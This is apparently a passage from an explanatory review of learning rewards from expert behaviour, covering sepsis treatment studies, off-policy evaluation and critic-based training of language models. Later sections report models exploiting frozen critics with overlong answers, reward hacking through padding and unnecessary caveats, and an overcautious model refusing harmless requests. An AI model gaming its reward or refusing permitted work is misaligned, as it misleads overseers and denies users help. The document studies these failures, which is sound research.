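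Yu and Huang tried seven combinations of indicators. The estimated death rate under the resulting policy ranged from 17.2 per cent, with only blood pressure and lactate, to 11.3 per cent, with those two plus oxygen and clotting time. So the same doctors' decisions led to a policy that looked worse or better than the doctors, depending on which indicators the researchers included.

The paper doesn't report the final weights, so readers can't check whether the weight on the lactate term is negative. It should be, because the term goes up when lactate rises, which is a bad sign. The paper also doesn't report any clinician's opinion of the reward or the policy.

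Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, didn't want to assume that doctors' decisions were nearly optimal. Their method ranks policies by quality and infers a reward from the ranking, much as D-REX does, but it uses medical rules where D-REX uses random noise:

1. Rules written with clinical experts look for three warning signs after each decision: a rising organ-failure score, high and rising lactate, and low and falling blood pressure. A decision counts as bad if more of these signs followed it than the average for similar patients.
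2. The method trains one policy to copy the bad decisions and another to imitate the rest while avoiding the bad ones. A third policy picks between the actions of those two at random.
3. For the same recorded patients, the method lists what each policy would have done. A neural network then learns a reward that puts the good policy first, the mixed one second and the bad one last.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a final policy on that reward.

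In the third step, each patient's condition changes as recorded, whichever treatment a policy picks. The inferred reward therefore reflects how closely treatments resemble the good policy's choices, with no information about how they would have affected the patient. Its standard for a good decision comes from the rules, which account only for the next few hours.

Perera and colleagues tested the method on 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database. The estimated death rate under its policy was 11.87 per cent, compared with 21.36 per cent under the doctors and 14.76 per cent under the best of the other methods. They also applied it to 1,601 patients with type 2 diabetes at a hospital in Singapore, with rules based on two measures of blood sugar. Under that policy, an estimated 58.2 per cent of patients would have ended treatment with poorly controlled blood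 sugar, compared with 73.6 per cent under the doctors. A clinician among the researchers helped with the study, but no independent doctors judged the policy's recommendations.

The two sepsis studies reached opposite conclusions about vasopressor doses. Yu and Huang's policy gave 35 per cent less vasopressor than the doctors did, and 40 per cent less fluid. Smart Imitator recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave, which Perera and colleagues say clinical trials support. Both studies used records from the same hospital, and both estimated that following their recommendations would save lives.

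### How much do the estimates prove?

The whole of the claimed improvement in both studies rests on estimates from past data. Estimating how a new policy would perform from records of an old one is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method, importance sampling, counts a recorded stay more heavily if the new policy would have been likelier than the doctors to make the same decisions:

estimated value = average over stays of (weight × total reward),

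weight = product, over the decisions in the stay, of P(action | new policy) / P(action | doctors).

But the product quickly becomes extreme. Suppose there are two treatments, doctors choose each half the time, and the new policy always chooses the first. With one decision per stay, half the records match the new policy and each counts double. A three-day stay with a decision every four hours has 18 decisions, so only one stay in 262,144 would match the new policy at every decision, and it would count 262,144 times.

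Some methods can reduce this problem. Perera and colleagues weight the reward at each step only by the decisions up to that point, so a stay that matches for just the first day still contributes to the estimate. Yu and Huang use a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from a model's prediction and uses the records to correct its errors. They also propose an estimator that varies less, but its bias can grow in proportion to the length of the stay.

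Even so, little evidence may remain. Smart Imitator's sepsis policy had an effective sample size of 860 decisions out of 37,915, about as many as 70 of the roughly 3,100 test patients would supply. The paper reports a death rate of 11.87 per cent, plus or minus 0.01. That margin presumably describes variation between computer runs, because 70 patients are too few to estimate a death rate so precisely.

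More records would make the estimate steadier, but they wouldn't remove the error caused by what doctors saw and didn't write down. In an invented example, a group of patients have identical records, and the dose of a drug doesn't affect whether they live. Doctors give a high dose to the quarter who look worst, of whom 30 per cent die, and a low dose to the rest, of whom 10 per cent die, so 15 per cent die overall. Importance sampling would estimate that always giving the low dose would cut the death rate to 10 per cent, but the rate would stay at 15 per cent.

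Both studies calculate their published death rates by estimating a policy's value under a reward, then looking up how often past patients with similar values died. Patients with high values died less often, perhaps because they were less ill to begin with, so their lower death rate doesn't show that a treatment that raises the value would prevent deaths.

### Mistakes, or reasons the record leaves out?

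Smart Imitator treats some of the doctors' decisions as mistakes. Islam's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, goes further by trying to work out which decisions in a hospital stay mattered. One of its methods divides credit for the outcome among the individual decisions, giving extra weight to moments when successful and unsuccessful cases were treated differently. It then learns a reward that ranks the successful cases above the unsuccessful ones. Another method allows for changes in a doctor's priorities as the patient's condition changes.

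Islam found that adding poor demonstrations without ranking them made the learned policy worse, but ranking them made them useful. The latest method did better than earlier ones on three sets of clinical records, but all the clinical tests were retrospective. The only live trial was in a classroom with 104 students. It tested a simpler method that had learned from other students' choices, and students scored higher with its policy than with a tutor that didn't adapt to them. That is encouraging for teaching, but mistakes in medicine do much more harm.

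Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the opposite assumption, that doctors are nearly optimal and the records are incomplete. In their example, treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but the records omit blood pressure. Ordinary reward inference would produce a reward that favours B and would count the doctors as wrong a quarter of the time. A policy trained on that reward would give everyone B, including the patients with low blood pressure, for whom A is better.

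Their method asks how much missing information it would take to make the doctors look right. It first fits an ordinary maximum-entropy reward to the records and freezes it. It then gives each stay its own adjustment to the reward, and looks for the smallest adjustments that explain the remaining decisions:

minimise the total size of the adjustments, subject to (mismatch with the recorded actions) ≤ a chosen limit.

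An adjustment counts once per stay, no matter how many decisions it affects, because a single unrecorded fact about a patient can influence everything the doctor does. In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment size was 1.1 or 1.2 with one hidden yes-or-no fact and 2.7 with two independent hidden facts.

Benac and colleagues then applied the method to the treatment of low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV. Each hour, doctors could give fluid, a vasopressor, both or neither. The table shows how often the model's choice matched the doctor's.

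| Information the method received | Match, ordinary reward | Match, with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time and all 14 clinical variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The rise from 63 to 89 per cent doesn't show that the doctors were right, because the method fits a separate adjustment to each stay and reached 90 per cent even without any information about the patient. The last column is more informative. Supplying the clinical variables more than halved the adjustment needed, while supplying weak ones made almost no difference. But the remaining adjustment of 5.63 is still well above zero, so either the doctors knew a good deal that the database doesn't contain or they weren't close to optimal. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, because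 a doctor's personal habit would produce the same kind of adjustment as an unrecorded symptom. Researchers can still use it as a warning against treating every unexplained decision as a mistake.

### What doctors write and what they reject

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) inferred a reward from discharge summaries, the accounts doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. A language model read each summary, scored the course of the illness from 1 to 5, and rated how much the summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis. The researchers then trained a reward on pairs of patients, using the same softmax formula as T-REX, and gave more weight to pairs whose scores differed widely and whose summaries were informative.

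The data covered 25,370 stays in MIMIC-IV. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is better evidence of clinical judgement than the earlier studies had, but it applies only to the scores, because the clinicians didn't judge the reward or the policy trained on it.

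The researchers set the scale in their instructions to the language model. A sudden death that might have been avoidable scores 1, and a slow, expected death scores 2. This ranking makes sense for judging the quality of care, but maximising it as a reward treats a slow death as better than a quick one, which many doctors and patients would dispute. A single score for a whole stay also doesn't show which decisions were good. For example, the learned reward penalised high doses for mildly ill patients. The penalty may be medically sound, or the few such patients who got high doses may have been sicker than their records suggest.

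Tan and colleagues avoided the usual off-policy estimates, arguing that these can't fairly compare policies trained on different rewards, as Yu and Huang had used them to do. Instead, they measured how far each patient's treatment differed from a policy's recommendations and tested whether patients with larger differences did worse, after adjusting for age, severity and other illnesses. Larger differences from the new policy were associated with more deaths, about as strongly as for policies trained on survival alone, and with fewer days free of organ support, more strongly than for the other policies. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

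Larger differences also went with heavier use of drugs and fluids, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that their policy achieves good results with less treatment. But this result is partly automatic, because a policy that recommends low doses will always differ widely from treatment with high doses. Tan and colleagues themselves say that their results show associations and not causes.

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose learning from cases where doctors reject an AI system's recommendation. Such cases are plentiful, since doctors override between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts, depending on the study. A discharge summary covers a whole stay and is written once the outcome is known, whereas an override concerns one decision and is made by someone who can see the patient. An override is also a judgement on what the system proposes to do,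 which is the most useful kind of judgement according to earlier sections.

But Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for an override. The doctor may know something that isn't in the record, disagree with the recommendation, lack the time, have to follow a local rule, or not feel able to carry the recommendation out. Only disagreement should directly change the reward. Their main example is a drug for heart failure. It counts as disagreement when an experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high, but not when a nurse who has never prescribed it refers the patient to a cardiologist to be safe.

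They warn that a system which ignores this distinction will stop recommending treatments that are right but difficult. Their remedy is to estimate each clinician's capability, from 0 to 1, and weight that person's choices by

β₀ + β₁ × capability.

Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians, with a capability of 0.2, reject the drug, and 15, with a capability of 0.9, accept it.

 If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, the rejections have a total weight of 10.5 and the acceptances 15, so the drug is kept. If β₀ is 0.5 instead, the totals are 24.5 and 21, so the drug is rejected. The remedy therefore depends on someone choosing how much weight to give the less capable clinicians.

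The method is also circular because it rates clinicians as capable if the current reward predicts their choices well, then relies on those clinicians to update the reward. A doctor who is right when most colleagues are wrong could end up with a low rating. Singh and colleagues recognise that the reward could come to reflect a bias the doctors share, and propose rejecting any reward that favours actions associated with worse patient outcomes. That check is difficult for the same reason as off-policy evaluation, because both require inferring from records what a treatment caused.

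The proposal grew out of a live system run by Singh's company, Altitude, but the paper reports no test of the proposal on patients or records. Singh and colleagues also point out that once the system stops making a recommendation, doctors can no longer accept or reject it, so no new evidence can show that dropping it was a mistake. They suggest still making dropped recommendations occasionally and checking them against guidelines.

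## What has happened when language models learned rewards from expert answers?

A language model, unlike a policy for treating patients, can produce thousands of bad answers in training without hurting anyone, but it is hard to tell which answers are good. For arithmetic or code, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward. No such program exists for poems, literature reviews or grant proposals, though experts have written many of each.

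The usual way to learn from these answers is supervised fine-tuning, or behaviour cloning, which trains the model to predict the expert's text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The alternative is adversarial inference, in which a critic learns to tell the experts' answers from the model's, and its score becomes the reward. Language suits this method in one respect. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the environment is deterministic, because each new state is just the text so far plus the chosen token.

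Developers more often learn a reward from people's comparisons of answers than from demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration is a polite reply, and a comparison adds a rude reply and somebody's judgement that it is worse. Comparisons are usually cheaper to collect, and when the model wrote the answers, they record what people think of its work. A critic trained on demonstrations may have only labels showing who wrote each answer. If the experts write shorter paragraphs than the model does, the critic can tell their answers apart by paragraph length as easily as by quality, and a correct answer in the model's own style counts as a bad example.

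### A reward for reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid this problem with a method called R-AIRL. Their critic learns from good and bad examples. The good ones are the experts' solutions and any model solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert's. The bad ones are the model's other solutions and copies of expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.

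The critic estimates the probability D that a token comes from a good solution, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). A "sparse" reward scores only the last token, an "interval" reward every fifteenth, and a "dense" reward every token. The model writes eight solutions to each question, and training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

The researchers tried three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions, which covered grade-school mathematics, a broad mix of academic subjects, and medical exams. People wrote the expert solutions for the mathematics questions. Language models wrote the rest, and doctors checked the medical ones. The table shows the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly.

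| Questions | Model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Automatic marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Academic | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
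| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings. Picking the best of three versions after seeing the results could make the method look better than it is, but the sparse-reward version on its own beat fine-tuning in the same seven. The gains in school mathematics were large, at 14 to 16 points, but the other four gains were only 1.7 to 2.5 points, about the margin of error.

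With Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the denser reward did far worse than fine-tuning, even though it gives more detailed feedback. Fanconi and colleagues call this kind of failure "reward–task decoupling". The learned reward rises, or the critic's accuracy falls towards 50 per cent, but the model doesn't get more answers right. In theory, the critic is reduced to guessing because the model now writes like an expert. It can also happen because the model has found something the critic misjudges, which is a form of overoptimisation. They think that scoring every token amplifies the critic's mistakes. They could see the problem because they had the right answers, which they also used to choose which version of each model to keep.

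The dense reward was still useful for choosing among solutions. When the researchers took 16 solutions from the model that scored 38.4 per cent and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose to 55.7 per cent. Choosing among 16 solutions optimises the reward much less than hundreds of rounds of training do. This kind of selection helped in 26 of 27 cases.

The learned rewards could also help to locate errors. The researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution, and in the best case the sharpest drop in reward came within seven tokens of the change 86 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent by chance. But the critic had trained on errors of the same kind, so this doesn't show that it would find other kinds.

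R-AIRL also depends heavily on checking whether the model's final answer agrees with the expert's. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding this check raised accuracy from 31 to 56 per cent and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. If the expert is right, the check does the same job as an automatic marker. So although the method needs no external verifier, as the paper says, it had something close to one. The check can't be used for tasks that have no final answer to compare, such as writing a poem.

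### Comparing two answers at a time

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) does not use this check. In its method, RARO, a critic sees a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the model. The critic reasons in writing, then judges which answer is the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as the critic and writes the answers that are compared with the expert's.

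In the mathematics tasks, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the model's and 0.55 for declaring a tie. It should therefore declare a tie unless it is more than 55 per cent sure which answer is the expert's. The model earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Without ties, the model's reward would become random once its answers were as good as the expert's. In one set of runs, the critic settled on a tie about 70 per cent of the time.

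Cai and colleagues tested RARO on a puzzle (combining four numbers to make 24), general mathematics and poetry. The table shows accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, how often a judge preferred the model's poem to a published one.

| Task | Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a marker | RARO | Automatic marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
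| Mathematics | 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO beat the best alternative by 13.7 and 8.2 points in accuracy, and by 19.1 points for poems. Fine-tuning didn't improve the larger model's mathematics, so a method can beat fine-tuning with only a small improvement. In mathematics, the experts' answers were only final results, so the critic could do part of a marker's job by checking whether the model's answer matched the expert's.

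The poems are a better test of the method's intended use, but the judge was GPT-5, another language model. GPT-5 had also written the prompts, by describing each of about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. Its judgements weren't the training reward, so the model couldn't exploit them directly. The result therefore shows that imitating published poets moved the model towards what GPT-5 prefers, but poets might not agree, since two language models may share preferences that poets don't. A blind comparison by poets or editors would be much better evidence.

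The critic may also have judged poems poorly. In mathematics, using it to choose among 16 of the model's answers raised accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. With the largest model's poems, the same procedure left the win rate at 25.0 per cent. Rewards also oscillated during poetry training, which Cai and colleagues say could reflect either instability or the many good ways to write a poem.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals from the titles alone, with real abstracts as the expert answers. Scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those of leading language models. This comparison only tests whether an abstract looks real, and a convincing abstract could still propose an experiment that wouldn't work.

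Their critic scores one answer at a time, without seeing the model's reasoning. On three tasks (multiplication, arithmetic puzzles in code, and working out chemical formulas), training with the learned reward, which made no use of a marker, worked as well as training with one, given a capable enough critic and enough training. On the code puzzles, training with a 32-billion-parameter critic gave better results than training with the marker after 4,000 steps, though the researchers had trained this model for longer than the ones it beat.

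### Frozen and continually trained critics

If a model starts to exploit its critic, for example by writing very long answers, the critic can learn to score those answers lower if it is still training, but not if it is frozen.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on answers from GPT-5-Chat, using a critic that compared their answers with GPT-5-Chat's. In one run, they first trained the critic on the answers of a fixed model, then froze the critic. After about 300 steps, the model trained against it was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike GPT-5-Chat's. When the critic kept training, they saw no exploitation over thousands of steps.

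This is good evidence, but it comes from one comparison. The frozen critic was trained on answers from only one version of the model, and might have remained useful for longer if it had been trained on a wider range. The researchers also considered answer length when choosing which versions of their models to evaluate, which partly explains why the final results contain no overlong answers.

A critic can forget earlier examples even if it is trained continually, so RARO draws half of the critic's examples from the model's past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed these past answers, the model cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer detected. The critic eventually rated every comparison a tie, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on general mathematics fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also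 keeps older comparisons to stabilise the reward, and shows that the reward depends on which of the model's answers the critic trains on.

A critic can also be good at recognising expert answers but bad at ranking the model's own. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) explains that this matters because training usually compares several answers by the same model and rescales the differences between their scores. If the critic correctly scores them all below the expert's answer but nearly equal to each other, the rescaling magnifies noise.

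Another disadvantage of a critic that keeps training is that it treats any recognisable difference from the experts as a fault. If the model found a better answer than the expert's, the critic could learn to penalise the features that set it apart. Penalising differences helps stop the model from drifting into behaviour the experts would reject, but it can also stop the model from improving on them.

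One remedy is to combine the critic with another reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) does this for live musical accompaniment, adding the critic's score to a reward for doing the task well. The task reward gives the model a goal besides imitation, and the critic penalises unrealistic shortcuts.

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly adds a learned reward for reasoning to an automatic marker's verdict. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with both averaged 41.6 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 38.4 per cent when trained with the marker alone. On one of the tests, the learned reward alone raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score by 13.6 points, from 46.0 per cent, while the marker alone raised it by 17.6 points.

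They also froze a learned reward and used it to train a new model on another set of mathematics problems. The new model did about as well as one trained with a marker, so a frozen reward doesn't always fail. But a marker had helped train this reward by deciding which of the earlier model's solutions counted as bad examples. That may have made the reward harder to exploit than a critic trained only on who wrote each solution.

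### Whose answers were they?

Many of the "experts" in these studies were other language models. GPT-5 solved the number puzzles for RARO, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the solutions for rePIRL. These experiments are a useful test of whether a small model can learn from a stronger one, but they can't show whether the method captures what human experts value. The experiments with school mathematics, poems and grant abstracts come closer to showing this, though human scientists judged only the abstracts.

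Fanconi, Cai, Chi and Wu trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models may make better critics, but they may also be better at finding a critic's mistakes. In mathematics, RARO's advantage over the best alternative grew from 3.6 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 8.2 with 7 billion, while its shortfall against the marker hardly changed, at 9.6 and 8.7 points. Most of the tasks were short, and none required a model to act over days or weeks, which would give a flaw in the reward more time to do damage.

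### Working backwards from a trained model

Cai and colleagues say that extracting readable rules from their critic is difficult, and that its preferences may change greatly during training. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, build a more readable reward from a small set of features of each response. This reward improved language models both when used to train them and when used to choose among their answers.

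Another approach is to let training finish and then infer what it rewarded. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, do this for models that developers have trained on human preferences. Solving the earlier formula for the best policy under a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength λ gives

reward = λ × log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt.

The method estimates this without calculating the probabilities. A network takes one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to score the trained model's answer highest. Beigi and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The inferred and known rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89. When they trained new models on the inferred rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the models trained on the known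 rewards 46 to 49 per cent of the time, so the two were nearly equal in quality.

A second network then splits the inferred reward into many small features, only a few of which are active in any one answer. Beigi and colleagues flag the features that contribute unusually strongly to answers known to exploit the reward. For a model that had learned to write overly long answers, they found 22 such features, including restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

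When an exploitative answer was paired with a normal one, the flagged features scored the exploitative answer higher 86 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 79 per cent for simple rules such as checking the length. Penalising the features also helped to repair the models. An overcautious model's refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while its rate for harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

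However, the diagnosis needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, so somebody must already know what it looks like. An exploit that nobody had noticed might still appear among the features, but a person would have to recognise it without such examples.
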